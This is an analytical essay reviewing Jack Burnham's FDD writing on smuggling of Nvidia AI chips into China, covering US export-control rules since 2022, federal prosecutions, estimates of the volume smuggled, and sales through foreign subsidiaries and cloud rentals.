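# Jack Burnham on the smuggling of Nvidia AI chips into China

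## Burnham's argument and the US rules behind it

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for building and running artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. These restrictions are export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls, grants the licences and pursues violators. Chinese companies have continued to obtain Nvidia's chips. Jack Burnham, a senior research analyst in the China Program of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), has written a series of short articles about how they do it and how far the US government is to blame.

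### Burnham and FDD

Burnham works on China's military, emerging technologies and science policy, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' profile *Jack Burnham*. Burnham previously held posts at the University of Alberta's China Institute and the NATO Association of Canada. Burnham's degrees are in public policy and political studies, not engineering or trade law, and a few technical and legal details in the articles are wrong.

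FDD is a Washington research institute for national security and foreign policy. It calls itself nonpartisan, which is a statement about parties; on China its output is hawkish. All six of Burnham's main pieces on chips end by asking Congress or the administration for tighter controls or tougher enforcement, so they are best read as informed advocacy. FDD published five of them as policy briefs:

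- 16 July 2025, with Miles Kershner, an FDD intern: *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China*, against renewed sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.
- 10 December 2025: *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, against the decision to allow sales of the much stronger H200.
- 20 March 2026: *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, on an indictment of three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer.
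- 15 April 2026: *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an op-ed for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The date comes from FDD's own list of Burnham's work.
- 2 June 2026: *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China*, on sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad.
- 16 July 2026: *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk*, after BIS confirmed that some H200s had gone to China.

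Each of the five briefs appeared within two days of the event that prompted it. They are each a few hundred words long and based on that week's indictment, hearing or press report.

FDD lists several other pieces that touch on the subject. One from 29 October 2025 covers technology passing from the United Arab Emirates to China and what it should mean for American AI exports to the Gulf. On 23 December 2025 Burnham argued that the new chip sales showed Beijing's growing leverage. Three more pieces from April 2026 deal with chip-making equipment and the theft of American AI technology. The list ends before November 2026, when BIS issued a rule on renting chips in other countries, a route that the six main pieces hardly discuss.

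John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited Burnham in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026. The letter concerned the technical help Nvidia had given DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Moolenaar wrote that Chinese military bodies had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models in hospitals and mobilisation planning, citing Burnham's brief of 27 March 2025, *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties*. Both texts use the word "reportedly", and Burnham was relaying what others had reported. The committee's footnote therefore brings the claim to more readers but is not further evidence for it.

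### The chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, and each adjustment takes a huge number of simple multiplications. A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor performs a few. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), counts GPUs among the chips that supply the speed and computing power AI needs. The links between chips also matter, because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Running a finished model (inference) depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory.

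Ranked by raw arithmetic, from weakest to strongest, the Nvidia models in this story are the H20, the A100, the H100 and H200 (which are equal), and the Blackwell generation. The A100 is the oldest, and the H100 succeeded it. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which makes it faster in use. The H20 is an H100 that Nvidia cut down for China. It has fewer processing cores but fast memory, so it is poor for training and quite good for inference. Blackwell is the family that came after the H200. Nvidia has also designed weaker Blackwell chips for Chinese buyers, so the name alone doesn't show how powerful a chip is.

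Burnham puts the H200 at nearly six times the power of the H20, which is about right for computing speed, though the two are much closer in memory. Burnham and Kershner are also correct that the H20's memory is better than the H100's, but they wrongly call the H100 a "previously export-compliant" line. According to CRS, BIS put the H100 under control in October 2022, and Nvidia then sold a modified version, the H800, in China. The error matters for telling lawful chips from smuggled ones, because in 2024 an H20 could be shipped to Shanghai without a licence but an H100 could not.

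### The argument

Burnham doesn't set out his full argument in any one piece, but the six pieces together make a connected case. It starts with China's AI companies not having enough computing power, which DeepSeek has acknowledged publicly. Burnham describes two costly workarounds, splitting a task across many weaker chips or using more electricity to run more of them for longer. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, also wants computing power for what Chinese doctrine calls "intelligentized warfare", the use of AI in command systems and weapons.

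Burnham argues that Chinese chips do not meet China's needs. In July 2025 he and Kershner wrote that China "cannot produce chips capable of training leading AI models" and that PLA units had chosen not to buy domestic ones. The claim about training is overstated. CNAS, a Washington think tank, found in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that two of the 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. That number is small enough to support the general point, but it is not zero. CNAS also credits American chips with larger supply and more mature software, so developers would have reasons to prefer Nvidia even if a Chinese chip matched its speed. Burnham's own later pieces are more measured. He wrote that Huawei had "produced improved alternatives" by December 2025, and that by June 2026 the PLA was running a growing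 share of Huawei processors while still ordering Nvidia's. The evidence supports the weaker claim that China cannot make enough good chips.

Chinese buyers therefore turn to American chips. In the CyberScoop op-ed, Burnham invokes the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Burnham argues that people likewise smuggle chips because buyers in a closed market pay well for them. Beijing has at times rejected American chips, however. CRS reports that Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington approved it, and in effect blacklisted a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for China. CRS suggests that Beijing may be bargaining for something better. Burnham thinks Beijing lets in as many foreign chips as it needs to relieve its companies while domestic production catches up, and can stop when it likes. Both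 readings are compatible with strong demand from Chinese companies, but they count against the view of some supporters of chip sales, who hope that selling China more chips will keep it dependent on American suppliers.

Finally, Burnham criticizes Washington's part in the smuggling. Export controls stop chips from leaving the country, but Burnham points out that a Chinese firm operating inside the United States can buy them freely, so the offence begins only when someone ships them out. Sellers police themselves. CRS notes that BIS guidance obliges them to look for warning signs, but that a "knowledge" standard limits their liability for where the goods end up. Burnham also thinks the enforcers are short of money and people, and compares the $122 million in federal spending on policing export controls in 2025 with a single smuggling case worth $2.5 billion. Comparing an agency's budget with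 the price of some goods cannot show how much enforcement would be enough.

Large-scale smuggling is no longer much in doubt. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators pressed him on how Nvidia's chips may have reached China and in what numbers, as McGuire (2026) recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

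Licensed sales do not really belong in this chain. When BIS approves a shipment, nobody has evaded the rules, and more agents or stricter customer checks would not have stopped it. Burnham objects to these sales because they strengthen the same companies and, through them, the same army. This is an objection to the policy, which needs different evidence from a complaint about enforcement.

### The rules since 2022

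The controls have changed almost every year, and Nvidia has redesigned its products to comply. CRS describes the early rounds. In October 2022, BIS placed export controls on the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, reducing the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, BIS revised the thresholds to include a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then released the H20.

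The 2023 revision also contained what lawyers call the headquarters rule. It requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the firm operates. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the rule to 17 November 2023.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It exempted the United States and 18 close partners, gave most other countries a capped allowance of computing power, and kept a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. It would also have restricted Chinese use of chips through cloud companies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For a year and a half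 it neither formally repealed nor replaced the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found the rule still on the books. Parts of it had restated older requirements, and exporters could not be sure whether those requirements still applied.

The administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 (CRS's chronology gives May, though its notes cite an Nvidia filing of 9 April). On 15 July Nvidia announced that sales would resume, and in August BIS approved exports of the H20 and a rival chip from Advanced Micro Devices, with the US government receiving 15 per cent of the proceeds. On 8 December 2025 President Trump extended this arrangement to the H200, with the government's share set at 25 per cent. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes how BIS wrote this into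 its regulations on 13 January 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, summarises it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, extended export controls to the remote use of chips, and began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers whose ultimate parent company is American.

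### Four routes to the same chip

The phrase "China is getting Nvidia chips" can describe four different things, and the law treats each differently.

Smuggling is the export of a controlled chip without the licence it needs. It usually works by diversion, in which the paperwork lists a buyer in one country but the goods travel on to another, often with a front company to hide who is paying. Transshipment, the passage of goods through a third country, is lawful unless it conceals a forbidden destination. Smuggling is always a crime, but whether an export counts as smuggling depends on the chip and when it was exported. The cutoff is October 2022 for the A100 and H100, November 2023 for the A800 and H800, and April 2025 for the H20.

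A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips openly, for a data centre in Malaysia, say. This has been unlawful without a licence since the headquarters rule of November 2023. Burnham traces the requirement to the Diffusion Rule of 2025 and concludes that dropping that rule opened a loophole, but the requirement is older than the Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie explain in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that BIS issued its guidance of 31 May 2026 because companies had asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 provision. The requirement had stayed in force, but companies were no longer sure of it, and enforcement may have lapsed.

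With remote access, a Chinese firm rents computing time in a data centre abroad instead of acquiring chips. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes this as a loophole that remained open until November 2026. BIS now requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, and smaller rentals remain outside this control. It is not quite settled whether all the earlier renting was lawful, because in the new rule BIS made assertions about past arrangements that Morrison Foerster consider contestable.

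A licensed sale is legal if the buyer keeps to the conditions. For the H200, these include a certification that the chips will not serve military users and a ban on giving such users remote access. The government's share of the revenue is legally doubtful. CRS points out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences, but leaves open whether either applies.

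The same chip model can reach China by more than one of these routes. Prosecutors announced arrests over smuggled H200s in the same week that Trump approved the sale of H200s to China. An H200 in a Chinese data centre today may have been smuggled in 2025 or sold under a licence in 2026, so counting the chips there will not show how many were smuggled.

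## Court cases and estimates of what they miss

Burnham's evidence for smuggling comes mainly from four federal prosecutions, two from late 2025 and two from March 2026. They differ widely in size and in how much anyone has admitted. In December 2026 they stood like this:

| Case | Route | Ordered or bought | Reached China | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (Janford Realtor) | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100s, 50 H200s, ten supercomputers | 400 A100s | Alleged |
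| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | US warehouses to Hong Kong and China | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | About $50 million, by prosecutors' estimate | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two men deny the charges |
| Super Micro | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | About $2.5 billion of servers | At least $510 million | One guilty plea, one denial, one man at large |
| Thailand | Thailand | 1,250 servers, the first 750 for $170 million | None | Alleged |

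### The four cases

The front company in the Florida case, Janford Realtor of Tampa, never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, allegedly used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, hiding the destination with false paperwork and invented contracts. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that they looked for customers in China before placing orders. Four hundred A100s left between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and the other of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Burnham's only figure for the case, $4 million in wire transfers from China, is a fair rounding of $3.89 million. On 1 December 2026,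 EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still presented the Janford scheme as an allegation. It also mentioned judgments and a ruling excluding key evidence in the five prosecutions it covered, but didn't specify which cases they came from.

In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients, and more than $50 million to fund the scheme came from China.

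Burnham describes this as an indictment of an operation accused of sending $160 million of chips to China, omitting the guilty plea and counting attempted shipments as deliveries. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth arrived, according to the local news site Covering Katy. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s, based on the plea deal. Dividing $50 million by that number gives roughly $28,000 a chip, a plausible price for an H100, so the two figures are probably for the same chips.

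The other two Houston defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty and were facing a jury trial when The Wire China reported on the case in March 2026. Gong's workers allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from chips in American warehouses and replaced them with those of a made-up company, SANDKYAN, before the chips went out as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched them do this in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company and allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to say that the shipment was going to China.

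The Super Micro case is much larger, and Burnham relies on it most. The alleged scheme used the server maker's ordinary sales process. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, told executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company ("Company-1") what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its Taiwan facilities, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False records named Company-1 as the final user so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the sales.

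The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers to get through inspections. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes, after the real ones had allegedly gone to China. In December 2025, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a security camera recorded the broker Ting-Wei Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Burnham writes that the dummies were in American warehouses ahead of "customs inspections", but the Justice Department says they were in a warehouse that Company-1 rented, and the inspectors came from Super Micro and the Commerce Department.

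Both of Burnham's figures for this case need correcting. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1, an intermediary, bought in 2024 and 2025, and nobody has shown that all of them reached China. The brief says the defendants "conspired" to ship that much, which is defensible, but the op-ed says prosecutors charged them with smuggling it. For the busiest period, late April to mid-May 2025, Burnham gives $150 million, but the Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million of servers went to China in those weeks, more than three times as much.

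The true total probably lies between the two official figures. Epoch AI quotes prosecutors' allegation in the indictment that Company-1 couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of them went to China. Epoch therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of equipment was diverted.

Burnham links the surge in spring 2025 to rising Chinese spending on data centres. Another reason may be that exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule in mid-May. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from the indictment in which Liaw promised a buyer 512 of Nvidia's B200s, a Blackwell chip, by February and added: "Let us run fast before May 13!" That August, a broker sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department announcement of other smuggling arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis and carried on.

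Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun must testify under the plea agreement if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is set for September 2027. The plea makes the scheme's existence hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove Liaw's part in it or the amount diverted. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported Liaw's not guilty plea in April, and he is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

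In the Thailand case, no chips were shipped. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order servers that they meant to send on to China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, and certified that they were not going to China. He paid over $20 million towards the order. During a compliance review, the seller found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails and noticed that Zheng's firm was in China. The chip designer then could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. A second order in April 2024, for 500 servers in another Thai company's name, also failed. The op-ed nevertheless counts these three among six men charged with smuggling "billions of dollars'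 worth" of chips to China.

### Buying chips inside the United States

In the March brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Burnham writes that the Super Micro charges are for "primarily customs violations" because Chinese firms operating in the United States "can freely purchase advanced U.S. chips". Burnham goes further in the CyberScoop op-ed, writing that smugglers are "often solely indicted for evading customs enforcement".

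The first claim is largely right. A sale from Nvidia to a company in San Jose is not an export, so it needs no export licence, whoever owns the company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) has since identified at least two Chinese-owned firms in California among Nvidia's customers. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company whose purchases Nvidia books as domestic sales, according to Faisal's summary of the investigation, *CBS Investigation* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that CBS also found some such firms had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Chinese ownership does not show that the chips went to China, and whether a resale to Southeast Asia needed a licence depends on the chip, the date and the customer.

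But "freely" is too strong. General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook, forbids anyone to sell, buy, store or transport a controlled item knowing that an illegal export has taken place or is planned. It applies inside the country, before the goods have moved, and the regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. The federal smuggling statute also covers people who buy or sell goods before export if they know that someone means to export them unlawfully.

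Prosecutors have charged domestic sellers. Brian Raymond, a defendant in the Florida case, owned an Alabama electronics distributor that Fortune (2025) describes as licensed to sell Nvidia's chips. He allegedly supplied the chips that Janford sent abroad. He faces smuggling and money-laundering charges, along with a conspiracy count and two further counts under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the licensing rules.

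In the Houston case, buyers allegedly told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. A seller who believes such a claim commits no offence, and neither does a Chinese-owned company that buys chips and keeps them in California. This gap in the law is real but narrower than Burnham describes, and it depends more on what the seller knows than on where the sale takes place.

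The claim about customs charges doesn't match the charges in these cases. In the Super Micro case, conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries the longest maximum sentence, 20 years, while the conspiracies to smuggle and to defraud the United States carry maximums of five years each. All four Florida defendants are charged under the same Act, as is Yuan in Houston. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan cites that Act and the export regulations but no customs statute. The complaints in the Thailand case allege both smuggling and export-control violations.

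Burnham's description best fits the cases of Hsu and Gong. KEDT (2025) lists the charges against Hsu as smuggling and an offence concerning export information, and Gong's as conspiracy to smuggle. Even in these cases, the exports were illegal because nobody had the licence the chips required, not because of unpaid duty. Burnham's brief is inconsistent on this point. He begins a sentence by complaining that prosecutors can charge only "export control violations" and ends it with "customs violations".

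### Nvidia's denials

Burnham uses the indictments to rebut Jensen Huang's 2025 denial of "any AI chip diversion". According to the court papers, the Florida A100s, Hsu's H100s and at least $510 million of Super Micro servers all went to China between October 2024 and mid-May 2025. Burnham also quotes the phrase "tall tales", which he attributes to Nvidia in the brief and to Huang in the op-ed.

Little of that was public at the time, and Huang may not have known it. But Singapore had already arrested three people in February 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, as CNAS noted. Nvidia had also encountered an attempt itself. According to The Daily Signal, the complaint in the Thailand case credits Nvidia and Super Micro with tipping off federal agents. A failed attempt is not strictly a diversion, so that case may not contradict Huang's statement, but the others do.

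Nvidia has since changed its position. In December 2026, Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). His written testimony is more guarded (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In it, he stated that no company can stop smuggling alone, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting". Both statements can be true even if customers that Nvidia trusted divert chips on a large scale.

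The cases are mixed evidence of how well Nvidia's checks work. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the Thailand complaint showed its due diligence working because the accused got no chips from the company, which is a fair reading. In the Super Micro case, the seller's checks allegedly failed for more than a year because one of its senior executives was helping to evade them.

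### The rest of the iceberg

The op-ed's headline calls the known cases the tip of an iceberg. Prosecutions can't confirm that because they cover only the smuggling that investigators found. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in the Florida case, said it would be "naive" to think the case was an isolated incident, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

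More cases have followed. In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, whose company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly sent servers to China without licences in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling*, 2026). Prosecutors value the servers at $300 million and allege that they went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China. Burnham mentions Taiwan, Thailand and Southeast Asia in general as routes, while the specific mentions of Malaysia and Singapore come from the court cases.

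Trade and procurement records provide evidence that doesn't depend on police investigations. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public data, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese government records also showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were bundled into much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

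These sums are far smaller than the $510 million in the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and believes its findings are almost certainly an undercount. The method is also most likely to miss careful smugglers, because a box of H100s declared as generic computer parts won't appear in a search for H100s. The records can't show how much smuggling there is, but they do identify some final users, which American indictments seldom do.

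The only estimates of the total number of chips smuggled come from models. The earlier one is from CNAS, which estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling methods, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and one in which cloud companies buy in bulk and pass on some of the chips. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

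Epoch AI published the fuller estimate in April 2026. It puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts chips by their computing power relative to one H100. Epoch reached the figure by estimating the total in two ways.

One estimate starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch listed twelve public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thailand case. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, so each known chip represents four smuggled chips. At the low end of the assumed range, 10 per cent, each would represent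 ten. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a reseller. The median estimate is 700,000. Epoch averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the first.

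The estimates have two weak points. Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud firm Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000, and the Megaspeed figure rests on press reports of chips missing from its data centres. Epoch allows that none of those chips may have gone to China. Epoch also assumed the detection rate, basing it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the first estimate cannot be cited as proof that most smuggling goes unseen.

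The market estimate doesn't use that rate and is still well above the known cases, which gives Burnham some support. But it isn't fully independent, because Epoch borrowed much of it from CNAS and some of the same brokers appear on both sides of the comparison.

If Epoch's median estimate is right, the public allegations cover about 43 per cent of all smuggling, and the cases Burnham cites cover about a fifth, assuming that every chip in them reached China. If the true figure is near the bottom of Epoch's range, most smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or an investigation. Burnham is probably right that most smuggling remains hidden, but the known cases may be much more than a small fraction of it.

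## Chips bought abroad, rented or sold under licence

Burnham's June 2026 brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies is about chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries outside China. Unlike smuggling, these sales may not have required anyone to hide where the chips were going. On 31 May, two days before the brief came out, BIS told exporters in a short guidance note that such sales require a licence. Burnham took this as an admission that the Commerce Department had failed to enforce its controls. He wrote that American firms may have sold China "an untold number" of high-end chips for over a year.

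### The headquarters rule in doubt

Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* describes how BIS created uncertainty by moving the headquarters rule from one part of its regulations to another. Under the original version of November 2023, a seller needed a licence if it knew that its chips were going to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. In January 2025, BIS folded the rule for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The headquarters rule for those chips then existed only in a provision that BIS had told its officers to ignore, so it was unclear whether the rule still applied. The doubt did not extend to weaker controlled chips, because BIS had never moved the rule for them.

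On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury inferred that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO's decision added to the confusion, although it cannot make BIS enforce anything, as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that by the end of the month an unsigned paper was circulating in Washington, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

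BIS responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirming that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. It said the policy of non-enforcement covered only chips for buyers without a Chinese headquarters or parent.

The guidance also let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using and servicing the chips they had, "until further notice". BIS did not explain why. Hogan Lovells read the clause as a sign that BIS did not want to disrupt working data centres. Without the clause, General Prohibition Ten might have made it an offence to run or repair a server that someone had exported unlawfully. BIS did not define "bona fide operators", and Baker McKenzie think the term could cover several kinds of business.

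At a House hearing in July, the Republican Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, why Chinese companies could keep Blackwell chips they should never have had. Kessler replied, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, an answer Huizenga called a "circle".

### Were the sales illegal?

Burnham's brief describes the chips as "illicitly sold", but also as sold through a "loophole" that Commerce had opened by dropping the Diffusion Rule. These descriptions conflict, because a sale through a genuine loophole is legal. Burnham leans towards the second because he traces the licence requirement to the Diffusion Rule. McGuire, a former State Department official, also wrote in a social media post quoted by Freifeld and Potkin that the gap had let Chinese subsidiaries buy Blackwells without a licence. Some Trump administration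 officials feared that the purchases had been legal, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

The lawyers have the better of this argument. Crowell & Moring conclude that BIS never suspended the 2023 requirement, and BIS's own conduct supports them. When it relaxed the rules for the H200 in January 2026, it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, as the Federal Register (2026) records. BIS can only deny a licence that somebody needs, so it was treating the requirement as live more than four months before the guidance. (The result was odd: a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but faced likely refusal for the same chips in Malaysia.)

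Even if Burnham's dates are right, the written law required a licence, because the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026. An unlicensed sale to a buyer known to have a Chinese parent was therefore probably unlawful throughout. Punishing the seller would be harder, because it could point to BIS's own announcement or argue that it had not known who owned the buyer, a defence under the 2023 wording. Hogan Lovells note that BIS can now pursue such sales without proving knowledge.

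"Admits failure" is also Burnham's interpretation. BIS acknowledged only that exporters had asked questions. In the July brief, Burnham went further and wrote that Commerce had "belatedly acknowledged" letting Chinese firms buy without a licence for over a year, but Commerce had made no such acknowledgement. A fairer criticism is that BIS left sellers unsure of a central rule for a year and then let buyers keep what they had bought.

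Nobody has published a count of these sales. One chip-industry source told Freifeld and Potkin that the number of chips was in the hundreds of thousands. An Nvidia official told them that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already imposed the requirement on it by letter. That statement doesn't cover what server makers did with the chips they bought from Nvidia. Burnham points to the surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but the region was building data centres for many customers, so the orders alone don't show who the final users were.

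### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also rent chips remotely without owning any. The controls applied to shipping chips, and remote rental does not involve transferring them to the customer. In May 2025 BIS warned that it might blacklist foreign firms that trained AI models for Chinese parties if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that BIS could do so "even where no export violation occurs", which implies that BIS did not think such training necessarily broke the export rules.

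McGuire writes that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, for example, committed to be the main customer of the cloud firm Megaspeed. Suppliers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was a Singaporean business on paper, and Alibaba could then rent them. The arrangement was lawful as long as Megaspeed really was Singaporean. BIS has restricted large rentals of this kind only since November 2026.

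Burnham has written very little about this. The June brief mentions Southeast Asia's data-centre boom only as a sign that Chinese subsidiaries were buying chips, and neither brief, June or July, discusses renting them. The omission matters for the remedies, because a company that can rent chips in Malaysia has less reason to buy them there or smuggle them into China.

### Megaspeed

Investigators in the United States and Singapore are now examining whether Megaspeed's apparent business was genuine. C4ADS found that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and had a complex ownership structure with possible ties to China.

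According to McGuire, who cites the New York Times, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, then its chief executive, to a newly formed Singaporean one in November 2023, about three weeks after Washington moved to block sales to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. With Alibaba's commitment, it then raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips.

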